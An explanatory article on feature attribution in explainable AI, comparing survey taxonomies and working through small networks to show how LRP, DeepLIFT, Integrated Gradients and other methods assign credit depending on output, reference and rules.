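# Explainable AI taxonomies and feature attribution: choosing, computing and testing layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and their alternatives

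## What a feature attribution is

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. An attribution method takes the model and one input and returns a number for each input feature, representing that feature's share in the prediction. The features may be the pixels of an X-ray, the words of a film review or the entries on a loan application. Feature attribution is a small part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of complex models intelligible to people. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes it from explanations by example, by rule or by counterfactual ("a smaller loan would have gone through"). Feature attributions are usually called local, because they explain single predictions rather than the whole model, and post-hoc, because they are computed after training. *Individual Explanations in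 Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) lays out these terms for practitioners.

A feature attribution divides a model's output into shares, one for each input. In a linear model, these shares can be read directly from the formula. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a formula that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. If the investor puts 1,000 into x1 and 10 into x2, the formula predicts 1,050 + 100 = 1,150, so x1's share is 1,050 and x2's is 100. Although x1 has the larger share, x2 has the larger coefficient, so which input matters more depends on which of the two is compared. A deep network has no such terms to read off, and researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute the shares. These include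 layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, and DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. Both start from the network's output and divide it backward, layer by layer, until they reach the input.

### A network and its gradient

A neural network is a function built from simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. With two inputs, this gives z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. The neuron then applies an activation function to z. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the outputs of the layer before. Training adjusts the weights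 and biases until the outputs fit the training data. The weights and biases then stay fixed, so the trained network is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x).

The activation function makes attribution difficult. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) points out that without it, a single linear layer could replace the whole stack. The shares would then be as easy to read as the investor's. With a ReLU, the effect of one input depends on the others, because they help determine whether the neuron is above or below zero.

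A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the middle logit falls from 1 to −1, the probability of the top class rises to 0.84 although its own logit is unchanged. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) generated images that a network would rate as typical of a class. They maximised the logit rather than the probability, because the probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. Sarpong and Commey likewise take the logit of one chosen class as the function to explain.

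The gradient of f at x is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes slightly. To compute the gradient, a forward pass through the network first calculates and stores the value of every neuron. A backward pass then starts at the output with the number 1 and works toward the input, multiplying by each weight it crosses. At each ReLU, it multiplies by 1 if z was positive and by 0 if z was negative. Where several routes lead back to the same neuron, it adds the values that arrive. Ancona and colleagues write the result as a sum over all paths from a feature to the output, where each path contributes the product of the weights and activation slopes along it. This procedure is called backpropagation, and it takes little computation. According to *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), the computation for a training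 step that uses it is proportional to the computation for the prediction alone. One backward pass gives the slopes for all features, however many there are.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a one-neuron example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), that shows how the backward pass works and a limitation of the gradient it computes. At x = 0.5, the ReLU receives 0.5 and is active, so the backward pass multiplies −1 (the minus sign in front of the ReLU), 1 (the slope of the active ReLU) and −1 (the weight on x) to get a gradient of 1. At x = 2, the ReLU receives −1 and its slope is 0, so the gradient is 0. But the output rises from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1, and x is the only input, so the whole increase is due to x. The gradient at x = 2 gives the correct local slope but doesn't account for that increase.

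### From slopes to shares

The gradient has no point of comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues add one by defining an attribution of the prediction at x, relative to a second input x′, as a vector (a1, …, an) in which ai is the contribution of feature xi. The second input is the reference input, which many papers call the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a reference by arguing that when people blame something for an outcome, they imagine the situation without it. Most networks can't represent a missing feature, so a neutral input, such as a black image for an object recogniser, has to stand in for absence. Shrikumar and colleagues also use an all-zero image for handwritten digits, where zero is the background, but for DNA sequences they use the background frequencies of the four letters. Choosing a reference is a substantial problem of its own, because changing the reference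 changes what the attribution measures.

Once there is a reference, there is a definite amount to divide. Sarpong and Commey write the target that most of these methods aim at as

a1 + a2 + … + an = f(x) − f(x′),

a property that goes by the name of completeness. In the one-neuron example with reference 0, the right-hand side is 1 and x is the only feature, so x gets 1, where the gradient gave it 0. With two or more features, completeness settles the total and leaves the split open. Most of the arguments between methods are about the split.

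People usually look at an attribution as a heatmap. Ancona and colleagues describe the common form, which arranges the numbers in the shape of the input and colours a feature red if it pushed the chosen output up and blue if it pushed it down. The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, one of the early ones for deep networks, instead shows the absolute size of the gradient, so evidence for a class and evidence against it look the same. For colour images, which have three numbers per pixel, they kept only the largest of the three magnitudes. A reader who doesn't know which convention a heatmap uses can easily mistake a pixel that counted against the class for one that supported it.

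### The model, the world and the audience

A feature attribution is an attempt to identify which inputs a model used to arrive at its output. If a bank's model turns down a loan applicant, the relevant inputs are the entries on the application form. What would make the applicant more likely to repay is a separate question about the world, and which account of the decision the applicant would find convincing is a question about the audience. A good deal of misuse comes from reading an attribution as an answer to one of these other questions.

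A model can make no mistakes and still rely on different features from the ones meant to determine the label. *AttributionLab* (2023) describes a network that reached 100% accuracy on an artificial dataset. The features meant to determine the label were in the centre of the image, but the network had learned to ignore them and rely on features in the corner. An attribution that pointed to the centre would have misrepresented the network, even though it matched the design of the dataset.

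In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) produced the same kind of gap with real measurements. They used a US health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They computed two versions of Shapley values, an attribution method from game theory. The version that breaks the statistical links between features gave body mass index zero. When those links were preserved, body mass index received some of the credit because it correlates with features the model does use, so only the zero describes the model itself.

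Chen and colleagues nonetheless defend the link-preserving version for a different purpose. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and ranking the genes by link-preserving values recovered more of the 40. Such a ranking is useful to a biologist choosing genes to study in the laboratory, who cares little about the particular model she trained, whereas a refused borrower wants to know only about the bank's model. The biologist still has to run experiments to find out what each candidate gene does.

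The mortality model also shows why shares should not be read as effects. Age pushed its predictions up, while blood pressure and waist circumference pushed them down. These shares describe how one fitted formula combined four correlated measurements, and they don't show that high blood pressure is protective. Sarpong and Commey collect three such misreadings from published applied work: that a feature caused the prediction, that one more unit of the feature would shift the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. All three conclusions require strong assumptions about how the data were generated. *cc-Shapley* (2026) goes further and argues that attributions are ambiguous without causal knowledge. A feature with a negative score may lower the quantity the model predicts, or it may be a suppressor, a feature that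 only helps the model subtract noise from another feature.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

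Checking whether explanations help people can fail to catch bad ones, because an explanation can improve people's decisions without reflecting how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Asking people to rate explanations directly is no better, since someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The problem also extends beyond heatmaps. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites evidence that people often find language models' explanations of their own predictions persuasive even when the prediction is wrong.

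A heatmap that looks odd may still be faithful. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) mentions the worry that a model might use a watermark on an X-ray to predict disease. If it does, a faithful heatmap highlights the watermark, and one that highlights the lung instead is misleading. But a strange heatmap can also come from a faulty method applied to a sound model, and Sundararajan and colleagues found it hard to separate the two kinds of error by experiment. Researchers can't observe a large network's "reasoning" directly and compare the heatmap with it, so they measure faithfulness through proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, arguing that any explanation simplifies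 the model and that some input will always reveal the simplification.

### Three small networks

In a network small enough to work out by hand, one can see exactly how a method assigns credit. Shrikumar and colleagues used three such networks to argue for DeepLIFT. The table shows slightly adapted versions of them, with their outputs at one example input and, for comparison, at some simpler inputs.

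| Network | Formula | Output at the example input | Output with only one input present | Output at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | o = max(0, i1) − max(0, i1 − i2) | 2 at (3, 2) | 0 at (3, 0), 0 at (0, 2) | 0 |
| Saturated | y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i1 − i2) | 1 at (1, 1) | 1 at (1, 0), 1 at (0, 1) | 0 |
| Threshold | y = max(0, x − 10) | 1 at x = 11 | (single input) | 0 |

The minimum network returns the smaller of its two inputs, provided neither is negative. It has two hidden neurons, h1 = max(0, i1) and h2 = max(0, i1 − i2), and its output is o = h1 − h2. At (3, 2) this gives h1 = 3, h2 = 1 and o = 2. In the original, i1 also connects directly to the output, but here that connection passes through a ReLU. This gives the network a regular hidden layer without changing the output for non-negative inputs. Credit is hard to divide between the inputs because i2 affects the output only by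 cancelling part of i1 inside h2, and the output is zero if either input is zero.

The saturated network's output rises with the sum of its inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. At (1, 1) its ReLU receives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and returns 0, so y = 1. Either input alone would have been enough to produce this output, so removing one changes nothing. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* shows that, for methods that satisfy completeness and a linearity condition, a positive attribution does not in general imply that raising the feature would raise the output. This network is an example. With zero as the reference, the attributions at (1, 1) must sum to 1, so at least one must be positive, but raising either input to give (2, 1) or (1, 2) leaves the output at 1.

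The threshold unit is a single ReLU with a bias of −10. It returns 0 for every x up to 10, and at x = 11 it returns 11 − 10 = 1. The bias makes the attribution to x ambiguous, because one can attribute 11 to x and −10 to the bias, or attribute just the output of 1 to x.

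## Classifying explanation methods by scope, model access and output form

A bank that has to explain a refusal, or a laboratory that wants to audit an image classifier, must choose among many explanation methods. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed about 350 papers and found more than 200 that proposed new ones. Surveys like theirs classify the methods by whether the explanation is built into the model or computed afterwards, whether it concerns one prediction or the model's general behaviour, how much of the model has to be open to inspection, and what form the explanation takes.

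Classifying methods by scope, model access and output form quickly rules out many of them, but does much less to distinguish LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients from one another. Integrated Gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, accumulates gradients along a path from the reference input to the actual one.

### The four questions

Some models come with their explanation. In a neural additive model, each input feature has a small network of its own, and the prediction depends on the sum of what these networks return. Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, write the general form as

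g(E[y]) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fK(xK),

where E[y] is the predicted average outcome, g is a fixed function, β is a constant and the network fi sees only the feature xi. The terms of the sum are the shares, as in the investor's formula. Surveys call such models intrinsic, ante-hoc or inherently interpretable. The label promises less than it seems to. Das and Rad note that some additive models need millions of decision trees to be accurate, and that a list of rules stops being a usable explanation once it has too many conditions.

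Post-hoc methods, such as LRP, leave the trained model unchanged. An organisation can therefore explain an accurate model it already has without losing accuracy, which Das and Rad count among the main attractions of the post-hoc approach. However, the explanation is a separate calculation and may be unfaithful to the model.

Explanations can be local or global in scope. An individual conditional expectation curve is local because it shows how the output for one example changes as one feature varies over its range and the others stay fixed. For the minimum network at (3, 2), the curve rises to 2 as i1 increases from zero, then stays flat because i2 = 2 is now the smaller input. For an example with i2 = 0, the curve is flat at zero. Partial dependence is global because it averages these curves over a dataset. The average for these two examples rises to 1 and then stays flat, which matches neither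 curve.

Authors disagree about what counts as a "global" explanation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) defines it as one that explains the model and its logic as a whole. Das and Rad also apply the word to methods that summarise attributions over many inputs. Partial dependence meets the looser definition but falls well short of the stricter one, because it shows the average effect of one feature, not how that effect varies with the other features.

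Model access is the most practical of the four questions. A model-agnostic method only needs to feed the model inputs and read its outputs. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) switches parts of an input on and off, records the predictions and fits a simple model to them. Grad-CAM is model-specific because it uses the gradients that reach the last convolutional layer of an image network, so the network must have one. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, recommend LIME, or a related method that averages over random masks, for commercial diagnostic models whose vendors don't give access to the weights and gradients. Nobody outside the company can run LRP or DeepLIFT on these models.

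### What comes out

Explanation methods also differ in the form of their output. Some give each input feature a score, called an attribution, such as the Shapley values that SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) estimates. Others produce rules, which state conditions that are enough for a prediction. Vilone and Longo describe Anchors, which searches for if-then rules with high estimated precision, meaning that the model nearly always makes the same prediction when the conditions hold. For example, the words "not bad" might be an anchor for a positive prediction in a sentiment classifier.

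Explanations by example show the reader real cases. One technique in Vilone and Longo's review selects prototypes from the training data by solving a covering problem. The prototypes should be as few as possible, represent the full structure of each class, and not fall in the neighbourhood of any point from another class. A counterfactual is an invented case, made by changing an input as little as needed to get a different prediction. A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate the original one. An analyst might fit a decision tree to a network's predictions and read the tree, assuming it copies the network closely enough.

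Concept-based explanations use concepts that people supply. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) can test whether stripes matter to a network's zebra class. The analyst collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, which gives a direction that represents "stripes". For each zebra image, the analyst calculates how fast the zebra logit rises as the activations move slightly in that direction. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra images for which this derivative is positive, regardless of its size. Das and Rad warn that a badly chosen concept produces a meaningless direction, and that the method is less effective for concepts that tend to appear together, such as cars and roads.

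The saturated network, y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i1 − i2), shows how much the output form matters. At (1, 1), complete feature scores must add up to 1. A rule for the same prediction could be "if i1 is at least 1, the output is 1", which holds for every non-negative i2 and remains true with the inputs swapped. A counterfactual that halves the output has to reduce the sum of the inputs from 2 to 0.5, since setting only one input to zero leaves the output at 1. The rule or the counterfactual shows a reader that either input would have been enough. Two scores of 0.5 don't show this, because a network that simply added half of each input would get the same scores.

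### How the surveys divide the field

Vilone and Longo classify explanation methods along five axes. They found two, stage and scope, already established in the literature, and added the type of problem (classification or regression), the type of input data and the output format. They subdivide post-hoc methods by model access, but not intrinsic methods, because almost all of those depend on a particular kind of model.

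The values on their output axis are numerical, rules, textual, visual and mixed, which partly reflect how authors display their results. SHAP is classed as numerical, LRP as visual and LIME as mixed, although all three assign numbers to parts of the input and SHAP values can also be shown as a heatmap. When choosing a method, it is more useful to know whether it produces scores, rules, cases, concepts or a substitute model than whether its results are shown as a picture.

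Das and Rad cover only deep learning and classify methods by scope, usage (whether a method is intrinsic or post-hoc) and methodology (how it calculates an explanation). Perturbation-based methods change the input and observe the output, whereas backpropagation-based methods send a signal backward through the network. Methodology therefore separates LIME from LRP by how they work, which is a better reason than how their output looks. Das and Rad's summary of 29 methods also has a column for model access, but it adds no information beyond usage, because all 23 post-hoc methods are listed as model-agnostic and all six intrinsic ones as model-specific.

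Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed more than 50 surveys. They found most existing taxonomies shallow, confined to a subfield or useful mainly as chapter headings, and they count Vilone and Longo's scheme among the shallow ones. In their view, locality and portability (their word for whether a method needs access to the model's internals) cover only a small part of what matters in an application. They want practitioners to be able to match a method's traits to the requirements of a use case. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, divide Schwalbe and Finzel's own taxonomy, published in final form in 2024, into three parts: the definition of the problem, the "explanator" that produces the explanation, and the metrics for judging it. A scheme of this kind can record far more about a method than the simpler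 axes can, and it includes evaluation, which they leave out.

Paterakis and colleagues also summarise several other schemes. One from 2018 classifies methods by the problem they solve: explaining a whole model, explaining one outcome, inspecting a model's properties, or designing a transparent model. Another, from 2022, divides methods into those used before, during and after modelling. Paterakis and colleagues' own scheme divides the entire workflow into data, analysis set-up, learning process, model output, model quality and the channel that communicates results to users. Most current explanation methods belong to the model-output part. Even an accurate attribution of a loan refusal doesn't show the applicant where the bank got its training data or how often the model is wrong.

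Innani and colleagues surveyed more than 100 studies in computational pathology, which applies machine learning to digitised tissue slides. They classify methods by stage, type (their name for model access) and scope, with a regional or slide level between local and global. A slide can have billions of pixels, so explaining one small patch is very different from explaining the slide's diagnosis. They combine these axes with five families of methods (backpropagation-based, perturbation-based, feature-based, concept-based and example-based) and base their recommendations on clinical questions. A pathologist might want to know where the model focused, how much each feature contributed, whether a region actually influences the output, which concepts or examples explain the decision, or what would change the prediction. Starting from the question is an improvement because two people with the same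 network may need different explanations of it.

### Nine methods on the axes

The table uses the strict meaning of model-agnostic: a method qualifies only if inputs and outputs are all it needs.

| Method | Stage | Scope | Model access | Output form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | post-hoc | local; an extension selects representative cases for a global view | agnostic | feature scores from a local surrogate |
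| SHAP | post-hoc | local; global when averaged over a dataset | agnostic or specific, depending on the version | feature scores |
| Integrated Gradients | post-hoc | local | specific: needs gradients | feature scores |
| Grad-CAM | post-hoc | local | specific: needs a convolutional layer and gradients | scores for image regions |
| LRP | post-hoc | local; global through SpRAy | specific: needs weights and activations | feature scores |
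| DeepLIFT | post-hoc | local | specific: needs weights and activations | feature scores |
| Partial dependence | post-hoc | global | agnostic | a curve for each feature |
| TCAV | post-hoc | global | specific: needs activations and gradients | concept scores |
| Counterfactuals | usually post-hoc | local | agnostic or specific, depending on the search | an altered input |

The table's entries are most useful for ruling out methods. With a closed commercial model, only LIME, the model-agnostic version of SHAP, partial dependence and counterfactuals found by repeated queries remain. A refused borrower who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual, which rules out all the methods that produce feature scores. An auditor who suspects that a network relies on some nameable property across a class could start with TCAV. The stage column does little to distinguish these nine methods from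 one another and mainly separates them from models such as the neural additive model.

### Why surveys disagree about the same method

The entry for LRP under model access contradicts two of the surveys. Vilone and Longo classify LRP as model-agnostic, but they classify DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and two extensions of LRP as specific to neural networks. One extension is for recurrent networks and the other is for networks with a particular kind of normalisation layer. Das and Rad classify LRP, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and TCAV as model-agnostic. Innani and colleagues describe the backpropagation family, in which they include LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, as typically model-specific.

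The surveys agree on how these methods work but use the word "agnostic" differently. Das and Rad apply it to a method that works on any network architecture, even if it reads every weight. Vilone and Longo define it more strictly, excluding methods that consider a model's internal components, such as its weights. LRP doesn't meet that definition, but they classify it as agnostic anyway, apparently because its original formulation assumes only a classifier that can be broken down into successive layers of computation. Their choice has some basis, because the studies they review include LRP applied to support vector machines and to image classifiers based on Fisher vectors, an older technique that doesn't use a deep network. But it still puts LRP and DeepLIFT in different categories, although both require access to a model's layers.

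Explanation methods need different degrees of access to the model, which a yes-or-no classification doesn't show. LIME needs only predictions. Integrated Gradients also needs gradients, so it works on any differentiable model, including ones that aren't deep networks, such as logistic regression. It is useless on an ordinary decision tree, because the tree's output is piecewise constant and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. LRP and DeepLIFT need each layer's weights and activations, and a rule for each type of layer. Grad-CAM needs a specific architecture. For someone planning a study, a list of which of these the software can access is more useful than a method's label.

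The name SHAP covers methods that need different levels of model access. Das and Rad describe KernelSHAP, which samples subsets of features and works with any model, and DeepSHAP, which adapts DeepLIFT to estimate Shapley values in deep networks. They still classify SHAP as a whole as perturbation-based and model-agnostic. Another version, TreeSHAP, uses the structure of decision trees. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, therefore treats model access as a property of the implementation. An author who writes only "we used SHAP" doesn't tell readers what access the calculation required or which approximations it involved.

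Attention weights complicate classification by stage. In the pathology models that Innani and colleagues discuss, a network combines many patches of a slide into one prediction and computes a weight for each patch as it does so. The weights are intrinsic because they are part of the prediction itself. Innani and colleagues still discuss them with the backpropagation-based methods, "for organisational convenience", since both draw on the model's internals. Das and Rad face a similar problem with deconvolutional networks, which map a layer's activity back to the pixels. They discuss these networks under perturbation, because the original study also covered up parts of the image, but later mark them as backpropagation-based.

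### From local heatmaps to a global finding

Like model access, scope is not a fixed property of a method, because anyone can collect local explanations and look for patterns across them. SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), introduced in 2019, does this systematically. As Das and Rad describe it, the analyst computes an LRP heatmap for each image in a dataset, shrinks all the heatmaps to the same size and groups them by spectral clustering. This technique represents the similarities between heatmaps as a matrix and uses its eigenvalues and eigenvectors to find groups. A large gap between successive eigenvalues indicates how many well-separated groups there are. The analyst can then plot the groups in two dimensions and inspect the images in each.

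In Vilone and Longo's example, a network classifies photographs of animals. The heatmaps might highlight the horse in most horse pictures but the rider in one cluster of them. Such a cluster suggests that the network has learned to treat riders as evidence for horses, whereas a single heatmap highlighting the rider could be an oddity. Das and Rad reproduce a related case from the original SpRAy study, in which a classifier relied on text printed in the images, such as a source tag.

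The result is global only across the dataset that the analyst clustered, so it will not reveal a shortcut that the network uses only on other images. It also depends on how the heatmaps were computed, and a different LRP rule could produce different clusters. The clustering only sorts the heatmaps, so a person has to recognise that a group has riders in common.

Das and Rad mark LRP as both local and global because of extensions like this one. They list SpRAy separately as global, and Integrated Gradients as local only. The principle is hard to see, because one could cluster Integrated Gradients heatmaps in the same way. Zhong's view that scope depends on the question and on the evidence the analyst examines is more convincing. An LRP heatmap can be a local explanation of the network's output for one photograph, or one data point in a global analysis of the network's general behavior.

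### Classifying the steps

More broadly, Zhong objects that a label describes a method as a whole, while many explanations consist of several operations. For example, a counterfactual search guided by SHAP computes feature scores, uses them to look for a changed input, and then runs the model on each candidate. One could reasonably call this procedure an attribution, counterfactual or post-hoc method, but none of these names specifies the order of the steps or the assumptions behind each step.

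Zhong therefore assigns each operation a role. Data interpretation establishes what the features mean and which changes are possible. Model interpretation identifies a mechanism the predictor actually uses, such as a rule or a leaf of a decision tree. Output interpretation records the model's predictions. Post-hoc analysis covers additional work such as fitting a surrogate, computing attributions or searching for counterfactuals. Aggregation selects and words the findings for a particular audience. The operations form a graph, and each claim has a record of its source, assumptions and limitations.

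This can expose a gap that a label would hide. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that a higher income would have led to approval, and it can document every step of the search that found this answer. If nobody checked whether the applicant could realistically raise their income by that much, the explanation still lacks the evidence needed to advise the applicant on what to do. However, these more detailed classifications rest on Zhong's own coding of each method, and Zhong accepts that frequent disagreement between independent coders would count against the scheme. A complete record also does not show that an explanation is faithful.

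### Three methods in one cell

LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are all post-hoc, local and model-specific, and all three return feature scores. Further axes from the surveys don't distinguish them either. All three can divide up a class score or the output of a regression model, work on images and other data, and count as backpropagation-based on Das and Rad's methodology axis. Innani and colleagues put them in the same family and recommend all three for finding how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

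A finer classification of model access separates Integrated Gradients from LRP and DeepLIFT, but leaves those two in the same category. Integrated Gradients needs only the gradients of the function that the network computes, while LRP and DeepLIFT also depend on how the network is built. Das and Rad repeat the objection that LRP and DeepLIFT can therefore give different attributions for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input. Zhong's scheme would also do little to distinguish the three methods, because it assigns any computation of attributions to post-hoc analysis. They would differ only in the assumptions that a careful analyst recorded.

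Methods with the same position on all the axes can still give different results, as the minimum network shows. At (3, 2), with zero as the reference, the output to divide is 2. Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to i1 and 2 to i2, and so does DeepLIFT with its simpler Rescale rule. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately, assigns 1 to each input. Two versions of DeepLIFT can therefore differ even when one of them matches Integrated Gradients exactly.

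Innani and colleagues advise anyone who reports an attribution to state the propagation rules for LRP, the reference input for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and the number of steps in the integration. The three methods appear to differ in these settings, so a classification that could help someone choose among them would have to start from the settings and from the mathematical question that each combination is used to answer.

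## Fixing the question before computing a score

Sarpong and Commey published a classification of this kind in July 2026. They sort attribution methods by five mathematical choices and argue that every method depends on at least one of them, whether or not its users notice.

| Choice | What it settles | Methods it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | what the model returns when only some features are present | SHAP, including KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP |
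| Reference | which input to compare with | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP |
| Path | the route from the reference to the input | Integrated Gradients and its variants, such as Guided and Blur Integrated Gradients |
| Perturbation distribution | which altered inputs count as close to the original | LIME, occlusion, RISE |
| Conservation rule | which quantity travels backward through the network | LRP, DeepLIFT |

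GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over references from the data. Guided Integrated Gradients adapts its path to the gradients along the way. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and sharpens it step by step. Occlusion covers one patch of the input at a time and records the change in the output, while RISE averages over many random masks.

The five choices separate three methods that the other surveys put in one cell. Integrated Gradients needs a reference and a path. DeepLIFT needs a reference and a rule for dividing contributions, and LRP needs a rule but no explicit reference. LRP also divides the output itself, while DeepLIFT divides the difference between the output and its value at the reference.

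The decisions about which output to explain and what counts as a feature come before all five. Sarpong and Commey put both at the top of their reporting checklist. Scores for single pixels, for example, are not comparable with scores for image regions unless the author states how the pixels map to regions.

A gradient map and a KernelSHAP explanation compute different quantities, so we should expect them to disagree. This makes disagreement between methods less alarming than it looks. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Before calling two methods contradictory, Sarpong and Commey would check that both explain the same output over the same features, then compare their value functions and references, and then measure the numerical error in each.

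### Logit, probability or margin

A classifier has at least two outputs to explain, the logit and the probability, and Shrikumar and colleagues show how much the explanations can differ. In their example, the sigmoid output o = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) turns a single logit, y = x1 + x2, into a probability. The reference is (0, 0), where o = 0.5.

At (50, 0) the output is almost exactly 1. The contributions to o must add up to 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and since only x1 has moved, x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0. At (100, 100) the output is again almost 1, so there is still only 0.5 to divide, and the two inputs get 0.25 each. The contribution of x1 to the logit has doubled from 50 to 100, yet its contribution to the probability has halved. (The published text puts the second output "very close to 0". This must be a slip, because the sigmoid of 200 is practically 1, and two contributions of 0.25 only make sense if it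 is.)

Scores of 0.25 each divide the probability correctly, but they mislead someone who compares scores across inputs and expects stronger evidence to get a higher score. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore explain the logit y instead of the probability o.

With several classes, the logit has a drawback of its own. If a feature adds 5 to the logit of every class, it gets a contribution of 5 to each of them, although the softmax probabilities don't change at all. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's mean contribution over all n classes:

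C′(x, ci) = C(x, ci) − [C(x, c1) + … + C(x, cn)] / n.

They justify the correction by noting that subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. The feature that contributed 5 to every class now gets 0. One that contributed 2, 1 and 0 to three classes gets 1, 0 and −1, so it now counts as evidence against the third class. Each corrected score is a feature's contribution to how far a class's logit rose relative to the average logit. That average weights all classes equally, so in a network with 1,000 classes it mostly reflects classes that were never plausible predictions.

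Explaining the probability weights the rivals differently. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a formula for Grad-CAM heatmaps before their final ReLU. If Ek is the heatmap for the logit of class k and pk is that class's probability, then the heatmap for the probability of class c is

pc · Σ pk · (Ec − Ek),

where the sum runs over all the other classes. A region that raises the logits of the target and a rival by the same amount drops out of the difference between them, whereas it would appear in the plain logit heatmap. Likely rivals also count for more than unlikely ones. The price is the same attenuation as in the sigmoid example. The weights pc · pk add up to pc · (1 − pc), which is less than 0.01 when the network is 99% confident, so the scores for confident predictions shrink toward zero.

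Networks are usually trained by comparing probabilities with the labels, which is an argument for explaining the probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) considers the view that the logits are the real output and the probabilities only a convenient way to display them. To be consistent, a developer who holds this view would have to train the network on target values for the logits. The closest common practice is to use a loss function that accepts logits, but this function applies the softmax internally and then compares the probabilities with the labels. The same paper also tried explaining the logarithm of the probability and, with few exceptions, saw no noticeable difference from the plain probability. For Grad-CAM, this follows from the chain rule. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so taking the logarithm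 only rescales the whole heatmap.

The choice between logit and probability matters most for methods that rely on local gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that these methods' results vary significantly between the two, and notes that attribution work often fails to distinguish them.

The person asking often has a particular alternative in mind. A pathologist may want to know why the model chose tumour rather than inflammation, and she can't learn that from a score for the tumour logit alone. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) explains the margin between two logits, za − zb, where a is the predicted class and b is the alternative, or foil. The paper attributes the margin to concepts, but the same target works for pixels or words. Using the margin also settles the dispute in the two-class case, because there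 the softmax probability of a is the sigmoid of za − zb. The margin isn't compressed when the model is confident, and evidence common to both classes cancels. With more than two classes, the user has to name the foil.

### The reference input

Sarpong and Commey use the product f = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1) to show how the choice of reference changes the scores. Integrated Gradients follows a straight path from the reference to the input and adds up each feature's slope times the distance the feature moves. From the reference (0, 0), both features rise together. The slope with respect to x1 is the current value of x2, which averages 1/2 along the path, so x1 gets 1/2, and by symmetry x2 does too. From the reference (1, 0), x1 doesn't move, so it gets 0. The slope with respect to x2 is x1, which stays at 1, so x2 gets 1.

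The output is 0 at both references, so the amount to divide is 1 in both cases. Neither completeness nor a requirement that the reference have zero output therefore rules out either answer. The first attribution explains how the output rose when both features appeared, and the second explains what x2 added when x1 was already there.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest that users ask themselves "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Their all-zero reference for handwritten digits compares each image with an empty one, so only the strokes receive credit. The empty space on the left of a 3 receives none, even though it helps distinguish a 3 from an 8. Someone who wants to know why the network didn't classify the image as an 8 needs a different reference.

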